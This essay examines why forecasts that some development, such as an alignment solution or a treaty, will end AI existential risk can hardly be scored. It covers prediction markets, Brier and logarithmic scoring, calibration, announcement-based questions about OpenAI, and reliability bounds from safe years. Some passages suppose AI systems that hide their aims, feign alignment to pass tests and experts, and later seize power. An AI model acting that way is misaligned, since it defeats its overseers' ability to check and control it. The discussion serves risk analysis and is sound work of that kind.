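# Why forecasts that a development will end AI risk can hardly be scored

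## What is being judged, and what it takes to score a probability

People who work on the risks of advanced AI often estimate how likely it is that researchers will solve alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend) or that governments will sign a treaty, and how much danger would remain afterwards. The danger they have in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Forecasting research, which developed in meteorology and later spread to politics and economics, has standard ways to score a probability, but they all need an outcome to compare it with, and remedies for AI risk seldom provide one.

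Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, put such remedies up for betting on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The price of an option, from 0% to 100%, serves as the traders' joint estimate of its probability. His market is titled *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. An "okay" outcome must achieve at least a fifth of the best attainable future, with no awful fate for people now alive. Yudkowsky wrote fifteen options, lettered A to O, each briefly describing how things might turn out well, and the market also has a catch-all for "something wonderful" that none of them describes. He warned that a long list of options can make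 good outcomes look likelier than they are. By late February 2026, 593 people had traded in the market, which closes in 2200.

| Option, in brief | Manifold, June 2025 | Manifold, December 2025 | Manifold, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Something "just works", such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being nice | 23% | 18% | 19% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough that safe experiments always keep ahead of the deadly problems | 5% | 5% | 18% |
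| C. Ordinary alignment work succeeds on the first critical try, because the problem is easier than Yudkowsky thinks | 8% | 7% | 9% |
| M. AI systems do the alignment research for us | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| K. Someone discovers a new kind of AI that is much easier to align, and it overtakes deep learning | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| E. The AI's strange motives happen to produce a cheerful universe | 1% | 33% | 1.3% |

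In the February prices, options J, I and C, in which the problem turns out to be milder than feared, add up to 46%. The two options in which humanity deliberately holds AI back, A and B, add up to 9%.

These prices are weak evidence, even of what the traders believe. Option E went from 1% to 33% and back to 1.3% within nine months, and no event in the world explains the swings. One Manifold trader calculated that a bet of three units of play money would raise an option from 0% to 10%. Others recalled that option K once reached 80%, apparently because a single trader, Krantz, believed in it strongly. On a sister market, where traders write their own options, "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" once stood at 14%. And because the market closes so far in the future, a bettor does best by guessing where other bettors will push the price next.

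### The parts of a risk-ending claim

Suppose the prices were steady and sincere. It would still be unclear what they had to do with ending a risk.

Write D for a development: any event, discovery, policy or institution that someone proposes as a remedy for AI risk. Option K is a development in this sense, and so is A, worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AI for a long time. Option I fits less comfortably, since gradual progress is something people would find out about more than bring about, but one can put a probability on it all the same. A risk-ending claim is the claim that if D happens, the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe becomes negligible and stays so. Write X for the catastrophe. Anyone who wants to act on such a claim needs three numbers (the upright bar reads "given"):

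- P(D), the probability that the development happens
- P(X | D), the risk if it does
- P(X | not D), the risk if it does not

The claim itself concerns P(X | D), which has to be close to zero. But a tiny P(X | D) is no recommendation for D if P(X | not D) is tiny as well. And P(D) decides how much comfort anyone should take today, because the overall risk is a weighted average:

P(X) = P(D) × P(X | D) + (1 − P(D)) × P(X | not D)

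A perfect cure with a 2% chance of arriving leaves the overall risk almost where it was.

People sometimes ask about the parts separately. Bayesian Investor's *AI Markets on Manifold* (2025) lists one market on whether the company that produces the first AGI will prioritize corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) and another on whether prioritizing corrigible AI will produce safe results. With corrigibility as D, the first is close to P(D) and the second to 1 − P(X | D). Neither covers what happens if the company has other priorities.

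Yudkowsky's question yields none of the three. It takes the good outcome as given and asks for the reason, so the price of an option is a fourth quantity, P(D was the reason | good outcome). Someone who expects catastrophe with 95% probability and someone who expects it with 5% can agree that J deserves 19%. To see how little the price pins down, simplify a bit: count every future without X as a good outcome, and let D take the credit in every good future in which it happens. Then

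price of D = P(D) × (1 − P(X \| D)) / (1 − P(X))

and three people with quite different views will pay exactly the same.

| | P(D) | Risk if D | Risk if not D | Overall risk | Price of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2% | 2% | 92% | 90.2% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 60% | 55% | 20% |
| Clara | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Anna thinks the world is nearly doomed and D is nearly a complete cure. Ben thinks D would help a great deal without ending the risk. Clara thinks D makes no difference, and pays 20% only because she expects the person who settles the market to credit it anyway. Anna pays the same price as Clara, although Anna comes close to claiming that D would end the risk and Clara denies it.

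### Outcomes and scores

A question's resolution is a ruling on how it came out, under criteria that its author fixed in advance. A usable question says what has to happen and by when. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024) asks roughly whether AI systems will have become able to reason well about philosophy, which some people would count as a development. In November 2025 the forecast from 44 forecasters was 11%. The question has written criteria and a scheduled resolution date of 1 January 2036. The criteria may not capture what matters, but somebody should be able to apply them on that date and give the forecasters an answer.

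Yudkowsky's market is much looser. It adapts an earlier market by another Manifold user. Under the earlier market's rule, as quoted by a Manifold trader, its author picks the option that comes closest to explaining why humanity survived, or a mixture if several reasons played a large part. Resolution therefore depends on one person's judgment of what caused humanity's survival, made at some unknown date after AGI.

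Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Meteorologists needed one first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. His own proposal is now the usual one. For a yes-or-no event, let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the forecaster's probability that it happens. The Brier score is

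(p − y)²

and lower is better. Its main rival, the logarithmic score, looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened, and takes minus its natural logarithm. Again lower is better.

A forecaster might give an 80% chance that a certain group of governments will sign an AI treaty by the end of next year. If they sign, her Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and her logarithmic score is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If they do not, the scores are 0.8² = 0.64 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If she had said 50%, she would have scored 0.25 and 0.69 either way.

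The two rules diverge for forecasts near certainty. If the treaty fails, a forecaster who said 99% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and one who said 99.9% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and anyone who said 100% gets an infinite logarithmic score. This matters for claims that a development will end AI risk, because calling a risk "negligible" means giving it a probability very close to zero.

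What the Brier and logarithmic scores share is that they are proper. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the term, a rule is proper if a forecaster who wants to keep her expected penalty as low as possible can do no better than to report what she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. They credit Brier with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The proof for his score is short. Let q be what the forecaster really believes and p what she reports. Her expected score, by her own lights, is

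q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on her report, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

With a true belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% makes it 0.30.

A rule that looks equally sensible can fail to reward honesty. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, without the square, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain. The rule would reward exaggeration, and readers of the scores couldn't tell a confident expert from an exaggerating one.

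Proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently, so propriety alone does not always settle which rule to use. Suppose two forecasters answer ten questions. The cautious one gives 65% to the actual outcome every time. The bold one gives it 99% on nine questions and 1% on the tenth. If lower scores are better, the bold forecaster wins on average Brier score, 0.098 to 0.123, but the cautious one wins on average logarithmic score, 0.43 to 0.47. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements between proper rules can persist even with unlimited data, as long as the forecasters are imperfect. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. For someone who makes bold claims about AI risk, the choice between them depends on how heavily to penalize one very large miss.

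### Calibration, and why the weather is different

We can learn little about a forecaster from a single score. An 80% forecast that governments will sign a treaty may have been wise even if they never sign. People usually want to know whether they can take a forecaster's probabilities at face value. The standard test is calibration, which checks whether about 70% of the things the forecaster calls 70% likely actually happen.

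Calibration is one ingredient of a good Brier score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a paper on sequences of forecasts, splits the average Brier score into the two classic parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it. The refinement part is how much outcomes vary among occasions given the same forecast. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 60% on 40 days, 24 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.21, because only the second separates the days when rain is more likely from those when it is less likely.

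Either way, the test relies on frequencies, which take many trials to measure. After one forecast of 70%, the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, so even a perfect forecaster looks badly wrong. By chance alone, the frequency will typically be about 14 points off after ten independent forecasts at 70%, and between 4 and 5 points off after a hundred. Estimating the frequency to within ten points either way, at 95% confidence, takes about 80 resolved forecasts, all at 70%.

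Small probabilities are harder to score. If a forecaster gives each of a thousand events a one-in-a-thousand chance, and those probabilities are correct, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If the true rate is double what she says, that chance is 14%. A thousand resolved questions would barely begin to tell the two cases apart.

Weather forecasters can gather enough cases to meet this requirement. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning knows by midnight whether it rained, and has 365 outcomes by the end of the year. If she spread her forecasts evenly over ten levels of probability, she would have the 80 cases at each level in a little over two years. If it rained on only half the days she gave a 70% chance, she could see that and adjust. Meteorological services routinely check their forecasts. *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988)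 describes the Brier score as one of the most widely used measures for probability of precipitation forecasts, and mentions that the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified version of it. It is also simple to compare forecasters by averaging each one's scores over the same days and preferring the lower average, which is the procedure that Waghmare and Ziegel give for competing forecasts in general.

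Suppose someone says that solving alignment would cut AI risk from 40% to 0.1%. However often she repeats or rewords the claim, it is about one future, and there is no set time when it can be checked against what happened. If she habitually overrates remedies by a factor of a hundred, she won't find out from experience.

### The argument

The case that forecasts of this kind can hardly be scored runs as follows.

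1. **A score needs an outcome.** The Brier and logarithmic rules both take a probability and a result. Without the result there is nothing to compute.

2. **The end of a risk is not an observable outcome.** People can watch governments sign a treaty. That the chance of catastrophe has become negligible and will stay so is a statement about everything that might happen afterwards, and no event marks the moment at which it becomes true.

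3. **One surviving world discriminates poorly.** Suppose people agree to look at a fixed date instead, and humanity is alive on that date. Forecasters who put the risk at 1% and at 20% all thought survival the likelier result, so it does little to separate them.

4. **Survival does not show what caused it.** If D happens and no catastrophe follows, D may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

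5. **Only survivors score.** An extinction would prove the optimists wrong and leave nobody to record it. As one trader remarked on Manifold, "you can't collect if you're dead".

A probability that some development will end AI risk can hardly be scored, and the people who give such probabilities get almost none of the feedback that weather forecasters learn from.

The conclusion applies to P(X | D) and P(X | not D). P(D) can often be scored, because a forecasting question about a treaty or a new kind of AI can have a date and written criteria, though criteria for "alignment is solved" would be hard to write.

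## What would count as AI risk having ended

A forecasting question on whether AI risk will end has to specify what would count as the end. This is easy for some risks. If astronomers fear that an asteroid will hit the Earth on a particular afternoon, by evening it has either hit or missed, and the danger from that pass is over. AI risk has no comparable date, because after any success somebody can still build a more capable system, put an old one to a new use, or drop a precaution that was working.

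### A chance with no last day

A risk is a chance that something bad will happen, and the chance can be high even when nothing does. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still driven dangerously. So "AI risk has ended" has to mean that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe has dropped to almost nothing, not just that AI hasn't caused one.

The definition also has to cover the future. In 2010, the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before the end of the year was practically nil, since no AI system could do anything of the kind. People who worried about AI were still worried, because they were thinking of systems that others would build later. Someone who claims that a treaty or a discovery would end the risk means that the chance would be tiny in every year afterward, indefinitely.

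Evidence bears very unevenly on a claim of this kind.

| Statement | What would prove it true | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Forty governments will sign an AI treaty by the end of 2030 | Forty signatures in time | Fewer than forty when 2030 ends |
| AI will never cause an existential catastrophe | Nothing, on any date | A catastrophe |
| From now on, the chance that AI will ever cause one is negligible | Nothing, on any date | Strictly nothing, though a catastrophe would come close |

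Even a catastrophe would not strictly disprove the claim that its chance was negligible, because very unlikely things sometimes happen. But suppose an optimist put the chance that AI would ever cause a catastrophe at 0.01%, and a pessimist put it at 20%. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by 2,000 to 1, while survival would favour the optimist by only 1.25 to 1, even if we could wait forever to confirm it.

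The catastrophe itself can be hard to recognize, unless it is extinction or close to it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked forecasters for the chance that the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. In principle, someone could settle that by counting people. But an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, and "permanent" is again a statement about all future time. If AI systems took over in 2060 and kept people comfortable but powerless, people could argue for centuries about whether the loss was permanent.

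People might not agree on whether a takeover had happened. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a loss of control as AI systems that sought power against the intentions of their users and designers ending up as the dominant actors on the planet. He expects typical cases to be flagrant. But he does not count power that people hand over voluntarily, and he describes a spectrum between power given away and power grabbed by AI systems. A society that had gradually let AI systems run its companies, courts and armies could find it hard to say where on that spectrum it was.

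### Four things that people run together

Someone who says that the danger from AI has passed may mean any of the following:

- there has been no catastrophe so far
- the risk is low now
- the risk is low for good
- somebody has declared the problem solved

A risk-ending claim promises low risk for good. The other three are easier to establish, and each can be true while the danger continues.

AI has caused no catastrophe so far, but this has not settled any argument about AI. Carlsmith describes humanity as currently "avoiding" the alignment problem, because nobody has built superintelligent AI agents (systems that pursue goals and are vastly better than people at almost every mental task). He adds that humanity may not avoid the problem for much longer.

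AI risk can be low now because of a treaty that a later government abandons, or a training method that works on this year's models but fails on much more capable ones. The risk could also become permanently low without anyone announcing it. If AI progress hit a physical limit that nobody understood, people might keep worrying for decades about systems that no one could build.

Carlsmith carefully defines what it means to solve the alignment problem, but his definition is far from describing an end to AI risk. He says people have *handled* the problem if they have built superintelligent agents and kept control, but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or under tight restrictions. They have *solved* it if they have kept control, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

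Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment deliberately leaves out what he calls permanent safety. It also leaves out near-term safety, which means avoiding a loss of control for roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences. A developer could solve the problem too late, after a rogue AI is loose or more reckless developers hold most of the power. Carlsmith still thinks solving it would be very valuable, since people would then have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining danger. He is also suspicious of the wish for finality, which he sees as trying to "grip too hard". That attitude seems reasonable for someone choosing what to work on, but a forecaster needs separate probabilities for "researchers have solved alignment" and "AI risk has ended", and will overrate the solution by treating them as one claim.

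### A definition with numbers in it

A more exact definition starts from the annual risk, which is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in a given year if it has not already done so. Pick a level r and a number of years T, and say that the risk has ended if the annual risk stays below r in each of the next T years. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then less than

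1 − (1 − r)^T

which gives these ceilings:

| Annual risk below | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A constant annual risk, however small, makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually. The total risk stays low only if the annual risk keeps falling quickly. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every ten years, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is just under 2%.

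Deciding how low the risk must fall to count as ended is a value judgment. With 8 billion people alive, an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. Some people would call this negligible compared with the risk they fear today, and others would be appalled, so two forecasters could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the risk had ended.

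Fixing r and T would remove that disagreement, but the annual risk still couldn't be observed. An insurer can estimate the annual risk of a house fire by counting fires in many houses. There is only one humanity, so any figure for its annual risk has to come from argument.

It can also be unclear when a catastrophe happened. Suppose a company releases an AI system in 2035 that hides its aims, and the system seizes power in 2060, once it controls enough of the economy. Nothing goes wrong from 2036 to 2059, so those years were safe if the annual risk refers to the year of the takeover. But if it refers to the last moment when people could have prevented the takeover, the catastrophe may have come unnoticed in 2035. The second definition is more useful for deciding what to do, but it depends on a moment that people could identify only afterwards, if at all.

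Most of the T years are still to come when anyone wants to rely on the definition. An official who certifies in 2040 that AI risk has ended, to a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for a century, is forecasting the risk for every year up to 2140. The definition makes her forecast precise, but she still has nothing to check it against.

### Who could measure an "okay" future?

Yudkowsky's Manifold market sets a high standard for an "okay" outcome. The outcome must achieve at least a fifth of the maximum attainable value, and existing people must not die or suffer another awful fate. He ties the maximum to "full Coherent Extrapolated Volition done correctly". Coherent extrapolated volition is his term for what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better.

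To apply this criterion when the market closes in 2200, someone would have to value both the best attainable future, which would not have happened, and the actual future, most of which would still lie ahead. She would have to measure both in a unit that everyone accepted, then divide one by the other. Anyone who could work out what an idealized humanity would want would already have achieved much of what the criterion treats as perfection.

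Even if outcomes could be measured perfectly, the market's criterion would not show whether AI risk had ended. Suppose AI becomes entirely safe in 2100 and people live happily on Earth for another billion years. If they could have settled thousands of galaxies, they may have achieved far less than a fifth of the maximum, in which case the outcome would not count as okay even though the risk ended in 2100. Or suppose the world is thriving in 2200 and on course for much more than a fifth. The market could resolve in favor of one reason for the success, and a new generation of AI systems could still destroy everything in 2300.

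The part about existing people may be easier to check, but it has an exception. Option L, in which civilization collapses before AGI and a wiser one replaces it, counts as okay even if many people now alive die. So two outcomes with the same death toll could get different verdicts, depending on how the deaths came about.

The options also overlap. AI progress could be gradual (I), ordinary alignment work could turn out to be easier than Yudkowsky expects (C), AI systems could do much of that work (M), and training on human data could achieve most of the remaining alignment (J). These fit together fairly well, so one future could match all four options. Yudkowsky notes that option O, in which early AI makes civilization saner and better at coordinating, does not exclude the others. The sister market has the same problem. Its leading answer on Manifold at one point was "We create a truth economy",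 at 15%, just ahead of the plea that Yudkowsky listen to Krantz. Krantz was the one promoting a truth economy, so both could easily come true.

The meaning of the catch-all option also depends on what else is on the list, and Yudkowsky warns that it may change if someone adds options. A trader who buys "something wonderful" today could find next year that a new option covers the future she had in mind. The catch-all's price on Manifold was 8% when 559 people had traded in the market and 16% when 593 had, but it would be rash to infer from this that the world's prospects had changed.

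The most troubling problem for the resolution is that people may try to settle the question too soon, and the criterion gives them no way to tell that it is too soon. In a comment on Manifold, one trader predicted that people would "think wrongly that the critical window has passed" and argue about which option had come true when none had, because the AI of the day would be neither quite AGI nor quite aligned.

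### Announcements in place of facts

A question that can be settled needs a public fact, usually a statement by a developer. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set a goal that was a natural subject for such a question: to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge of a new team. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale that research up. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

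OpenAI added in a footnote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. It also acknowledged that managing the dangers of superintelligence would require new governance institutions, and it left misuse to other teams. If OpenAI had fully succeeded on its own terms, it would therefore have dealt with only part of the danger.

On the same day, NMorrison (2023) turned the goal into a Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. It resolves YES if OpenAI publicly states before 30 June 2027 that it has met the goal, or that it is highly confident of having solved those challenges. A press release, technical paper or blog post is enough. Unlike the original goal, the question doesn't require OpenAI to convince other researchers. The forecast was 1% in September 2025 and still 1% in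 June 2026, by which time 218 people had made predictions.

That 1% is compatible with almost any view of AI risk. OpenAI might solve the problem in August 2027. Another company might solve it first, or OpenAI might solve it and not announce it, on its lawyers' advice. Conversely, OpenAI could announce success and be wrong, or it could be right and a competitor could still build a superintelligence without using its methods. Unsurprisingly, a small group of skilled forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected to learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from the answer.

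Eli Tyre, a Manifold user, created the market *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence*. For it to resolve yes, the company has to claim before 2030 that its existing techniques would be enough. Saying that it expects to develop them in time does not count, and neither does calling the plan a good bet at less than 95% confidence. A senior leader's remark in an interview is enough if no other senior leader disputes it. The market's probability stood at 21%, with only 12 traders.

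Tyre's companion question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* one, covers statements after 2027 and stood at 23%, with 24 traders. It resolves NO if OpenAI's leaders say nothing or contradict one another. Taken at face value, the two questions' probabilities leave at least a 56% chance that OpenAI will make neither statement, in which case both resolve NO. OpenAI has already written that robustly aligning and controlling superintelligent systems "requires more technical work". Repeating that sentence in 2028 would probably resolve the companion question YES, while silence would resolve it NO, even if the technical problem were the same in both cases.

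Tyre's pair improves on asking for a press release because it distinguishes between a confident claim, an admission of ignorance and a refusal to say. But all three are facts about OpenAI. A company may have commercial reasons to sound confident and legal reasons to sound unsure, and forecasters who know the company well may predict its statements accurately without knowing anything about alignment.

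A fourth question can be resolved by something even further from the risk. On Manifold, 163 traders bet on *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* before 2027. To count, a breakthrough had to be as important for alignment as the Transformer (the design behind today's large language models) was for deep learning. One example from the question's author was finding the circuit that does addition inside GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and editing it so that it makes specific mistakes. Another was detecting a language model that only pretends to share its makers' aims, and working out when in training the pretence develops. The author admitted that the standard was subjective and promised not to bet.

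The rules also said the question would resolve NO if the team dissolved or significantly reorganized before announcing a breakthrough. It resolved NO on 17 May, almost certainly in 2024 and under this rule. On 17 May 2024, Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* that OpenAI no longer had a separate superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike had left that week, and Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research.

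The departures may well have been bad news for safety, but the NO resolution was weak evidence about alignment research. It came more than two and a half years before the deadline, and it would have stood even if the same researchers had made the breakthrough a month later at another company. A YES would have been weak evidence too, because fully explaining how GPT-3 adds numbers would not remove most of the danger from superintelligence.

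### Asking the experts

With a survey, the company doesn't decide the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's question "No aligned AGI" resolves YES if by 2070 no AI system combines AGI-like abilities with good evidence of alignment. To show the abilities, a system must score highly on tests of general knowledge and programming. For alignment, a panel of experts must find that the system does well on the best available alignment tests. In a survey of leading safety researchers, the median respondent must also be at least 75% confident that the system is truly aligned rather than deceiving its makers, and fewer than a tenth of respondents may be less than 50% confident.

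This question is much closer to what matters than a press release, and it addresses deception directly. But 75% confidence leaves a 25% chance that the system is deceiving everyone, which is not negligible. One trustworthy system also does not make the others safe. And a YES could mean either that people have built AGI they can't trust or that they have built no AGI at all, perhaps because a treaty has held for forty years.

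A related Metaculus question asks what percentage of alignment experts, surveyed in 2029, will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. The forecast fell from 40.6% in September 2025 to 19.8% by June 2026. This question will have a clear answer, and its forecasters will be scored. But the experts have never seen a risk end either, and the score will only measure how well forecasters predict those experts' opinions, which is a useful skill.

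One of the Forecasting Research Institute's other questions explicitly uses a forecast as its criterion. In a 2070 survey, the leaders of top alignment organizations would estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2100, and the question would resolve YES if their median estimate was above 10%. A panel that rules decades from now will know more than today's experts, but it will still be estimating a probability.

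### What a clear question costs

Each of these questions can give the wrong impression in both directions.

| Question | Reassuring answer, but the risk remains | Discouraging answer, but the risk has gone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment | YES: OpenAI is mistaken, or a rival ignores its methods | NO: another company found the solution |
| OpenAI says it knows how to align a superintelligence | YES: its leaders are confident and wrong | NO: one senior leader disputes a correct claim |
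| OpenAI says it doesn't know how | NO: its leaders keep quiet | YES: they admit it, but a lasting treaty keeps anyone from building one |
| OpenAI's team makes a significant breakthrough | YES: the breakthrough concerns a small, old model | NO: the team dissolved and others did the work |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | NO: experts trust one system, and another is dangerous | YES: nobody has built AGI, and nobody ever will |

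Tyre's 95% threshold and his rule about dissent make a premature YES less likely, but they also mean that a single stubborn executive could keep the answer at NO after the problem was solved. A looser rule would stop one executive from blocking a YES, but it would make a YES based on wishful thinking more likely. A question writer can choose which error to risk more, but can't avoid both while the answer depends on public statements about a probability that nobody can observe.

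Forecasters who disagree about AI risk can get the same score on a clearly worded question. Suppose one is sure that OpenAI's competitors will make AI permanently safe by 2030, and another is sure that nobody ever will. Both might reasonably give 1% to an announcement by OpenAI before 30 June 2027. If none comes, both get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, which does nothing to settle their disagreement.

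One could treat the risk as over only when the developer says it is, the AI system passes the tests, and the surveyed experts agree. Requiring all three would be better than relying on any one of them, and it would catch a developer that was merely boasting. It would do much less against a system that was good at deception, because the same deception could get it past the developer, the tests and the experts.

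## How little one surviving world can show

Suppose D has happened, everyone accepts the same test for an existential catastrophe, and none has occurred by the agreed date. With no problems of definition left, we can score two forecasts made years earlier. One forecaster gave a 99% chance that humanity would come through safely if D happened, and another gave 90%.

If the world survives, a forecaster who gave survival a 99% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 90% gets 0.01. The first score is a hundred times lower, but survival is very little evidence that the first forecast was better. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it. Here it is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Someone who was sure that one of the two figures was right, but had no idea which, should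 move from 50% to 52% in favour of the first.

If we could replay history, it would take 32 safe outcomes in a row to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. People who disagree about whether D would end the risk may give even closer forecasts. If one says 99.99% and the other says 99%, the ratio is 1.01, and it would take about 300 safe outcomes in a row to reach 20 to 1.

### Counting years instead of worlds

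We can't replay history, but we could treat each year after D as a separate trial. Engineers do something similar with products that must almost never fail and are expensive to test. As *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains, they run the product repeatedly and, if it never fails, calculate what reliability this demonstrates. The simplest version assumes the same probability of failure in every run.

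If the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is r, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the annual risk were higher than r, a run of n safe years would have had less than a 5% chance, so r is a 95% upper bound on the annual risk. When n is large, r is roughly 3/n.

| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the annual risk | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years, at that bound |
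|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The bound is only an upper limit on the annual risk. After ten safe years, the true risk might be one in a billion, but those years alone cannot rule out one in four. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe years, and most people would not call an annual risk of 0.1% negligible.

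Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. Aviation authorities wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight from critical equipment on airliners, and manufacturers were starting to put complex software in charge of such equipment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what anyone could conclude from a program that had run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed that failures come at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of getting through a further time t is e^(−λt). An observer with no opinion about λ starts by treating all its values alike. After the failure-free run, she weights each value by e^(−λt₀), the chance that it would have produced such a run. Averaging over all the values, she gets

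chance of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure so far has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. For even odds of another billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

By the same formula, if fifty years passed safely after D, the chance of another fifty safe years would be 50%, and the chance of another hundred would be 33%. The chance of another safe century would reach 99% only after 9,900 safe years.

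Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is artificially ignorant and that real people start with opinions. But they found that an observer's conclusion then depends almost entirely on those opinions. In one of their examples, a program is required to have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has passed a test of a thousand. An observer who concludes that it meets the requirement must have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test raised her estimate by only four percentage points.

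It also doesn't help much that the same methods have worked before. If a method has succeeded on all n previous products, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If humanity has brought ten dangerous technologies under control, the formula gives an 11/12 chance that it will control AI too, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. This assumes that AI is a fair draw from the same collection as the other ten. Littlewood and Strigini thought this kind of assumption was probably too generous even for software.

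Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still stood by the basic argument. Faster computers could simulate far more testing, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers could be trusted. They also complained that readers thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody could ever demonstrate reliability. They had claimed only that any given amount and kind of evidence can demonstrate reliability up to some level and no further. This qualification matters for AI too, because a developer can learn a lot about how often a model fails tests by running millions of them, but she can't run millions of futures to see how they turn out.

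### Why the years are not alike

Even these modest conclusions depend on the assumptions that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent, meaning that one safe year does not make the next more likely to be safe.

AI systems change too quickly for the first assumption to hold. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises engineers to treat evidence about an AI system as expired once its model, data or tools change, and to retest whatever the change affects. This is sensible for a customer service agent, but applied to a whole civilization, it would mean that most of the record had expired by the time anyone wanted to use it, because the systems of 2040 will differ from those of 2030.

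The risk is also likely to rise as AI systems become more capable. Suppose it is 0.01% in the first year after D and doubles every year. The chance of getting through the first ten years without a catastrophe would be 90%, and people could then cite that decade as evidence that D had worked. But the chance of a catastrophe in the following three years would be 58%. If nobody builds a dangerous system until year thirty, the first twenty-nine years don't test D at all.

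The assumption can also fail in the reassuring direction. If D makes each year safer than the last, the bounds in the table are too pessimistic. But the record looks the same in both cases.

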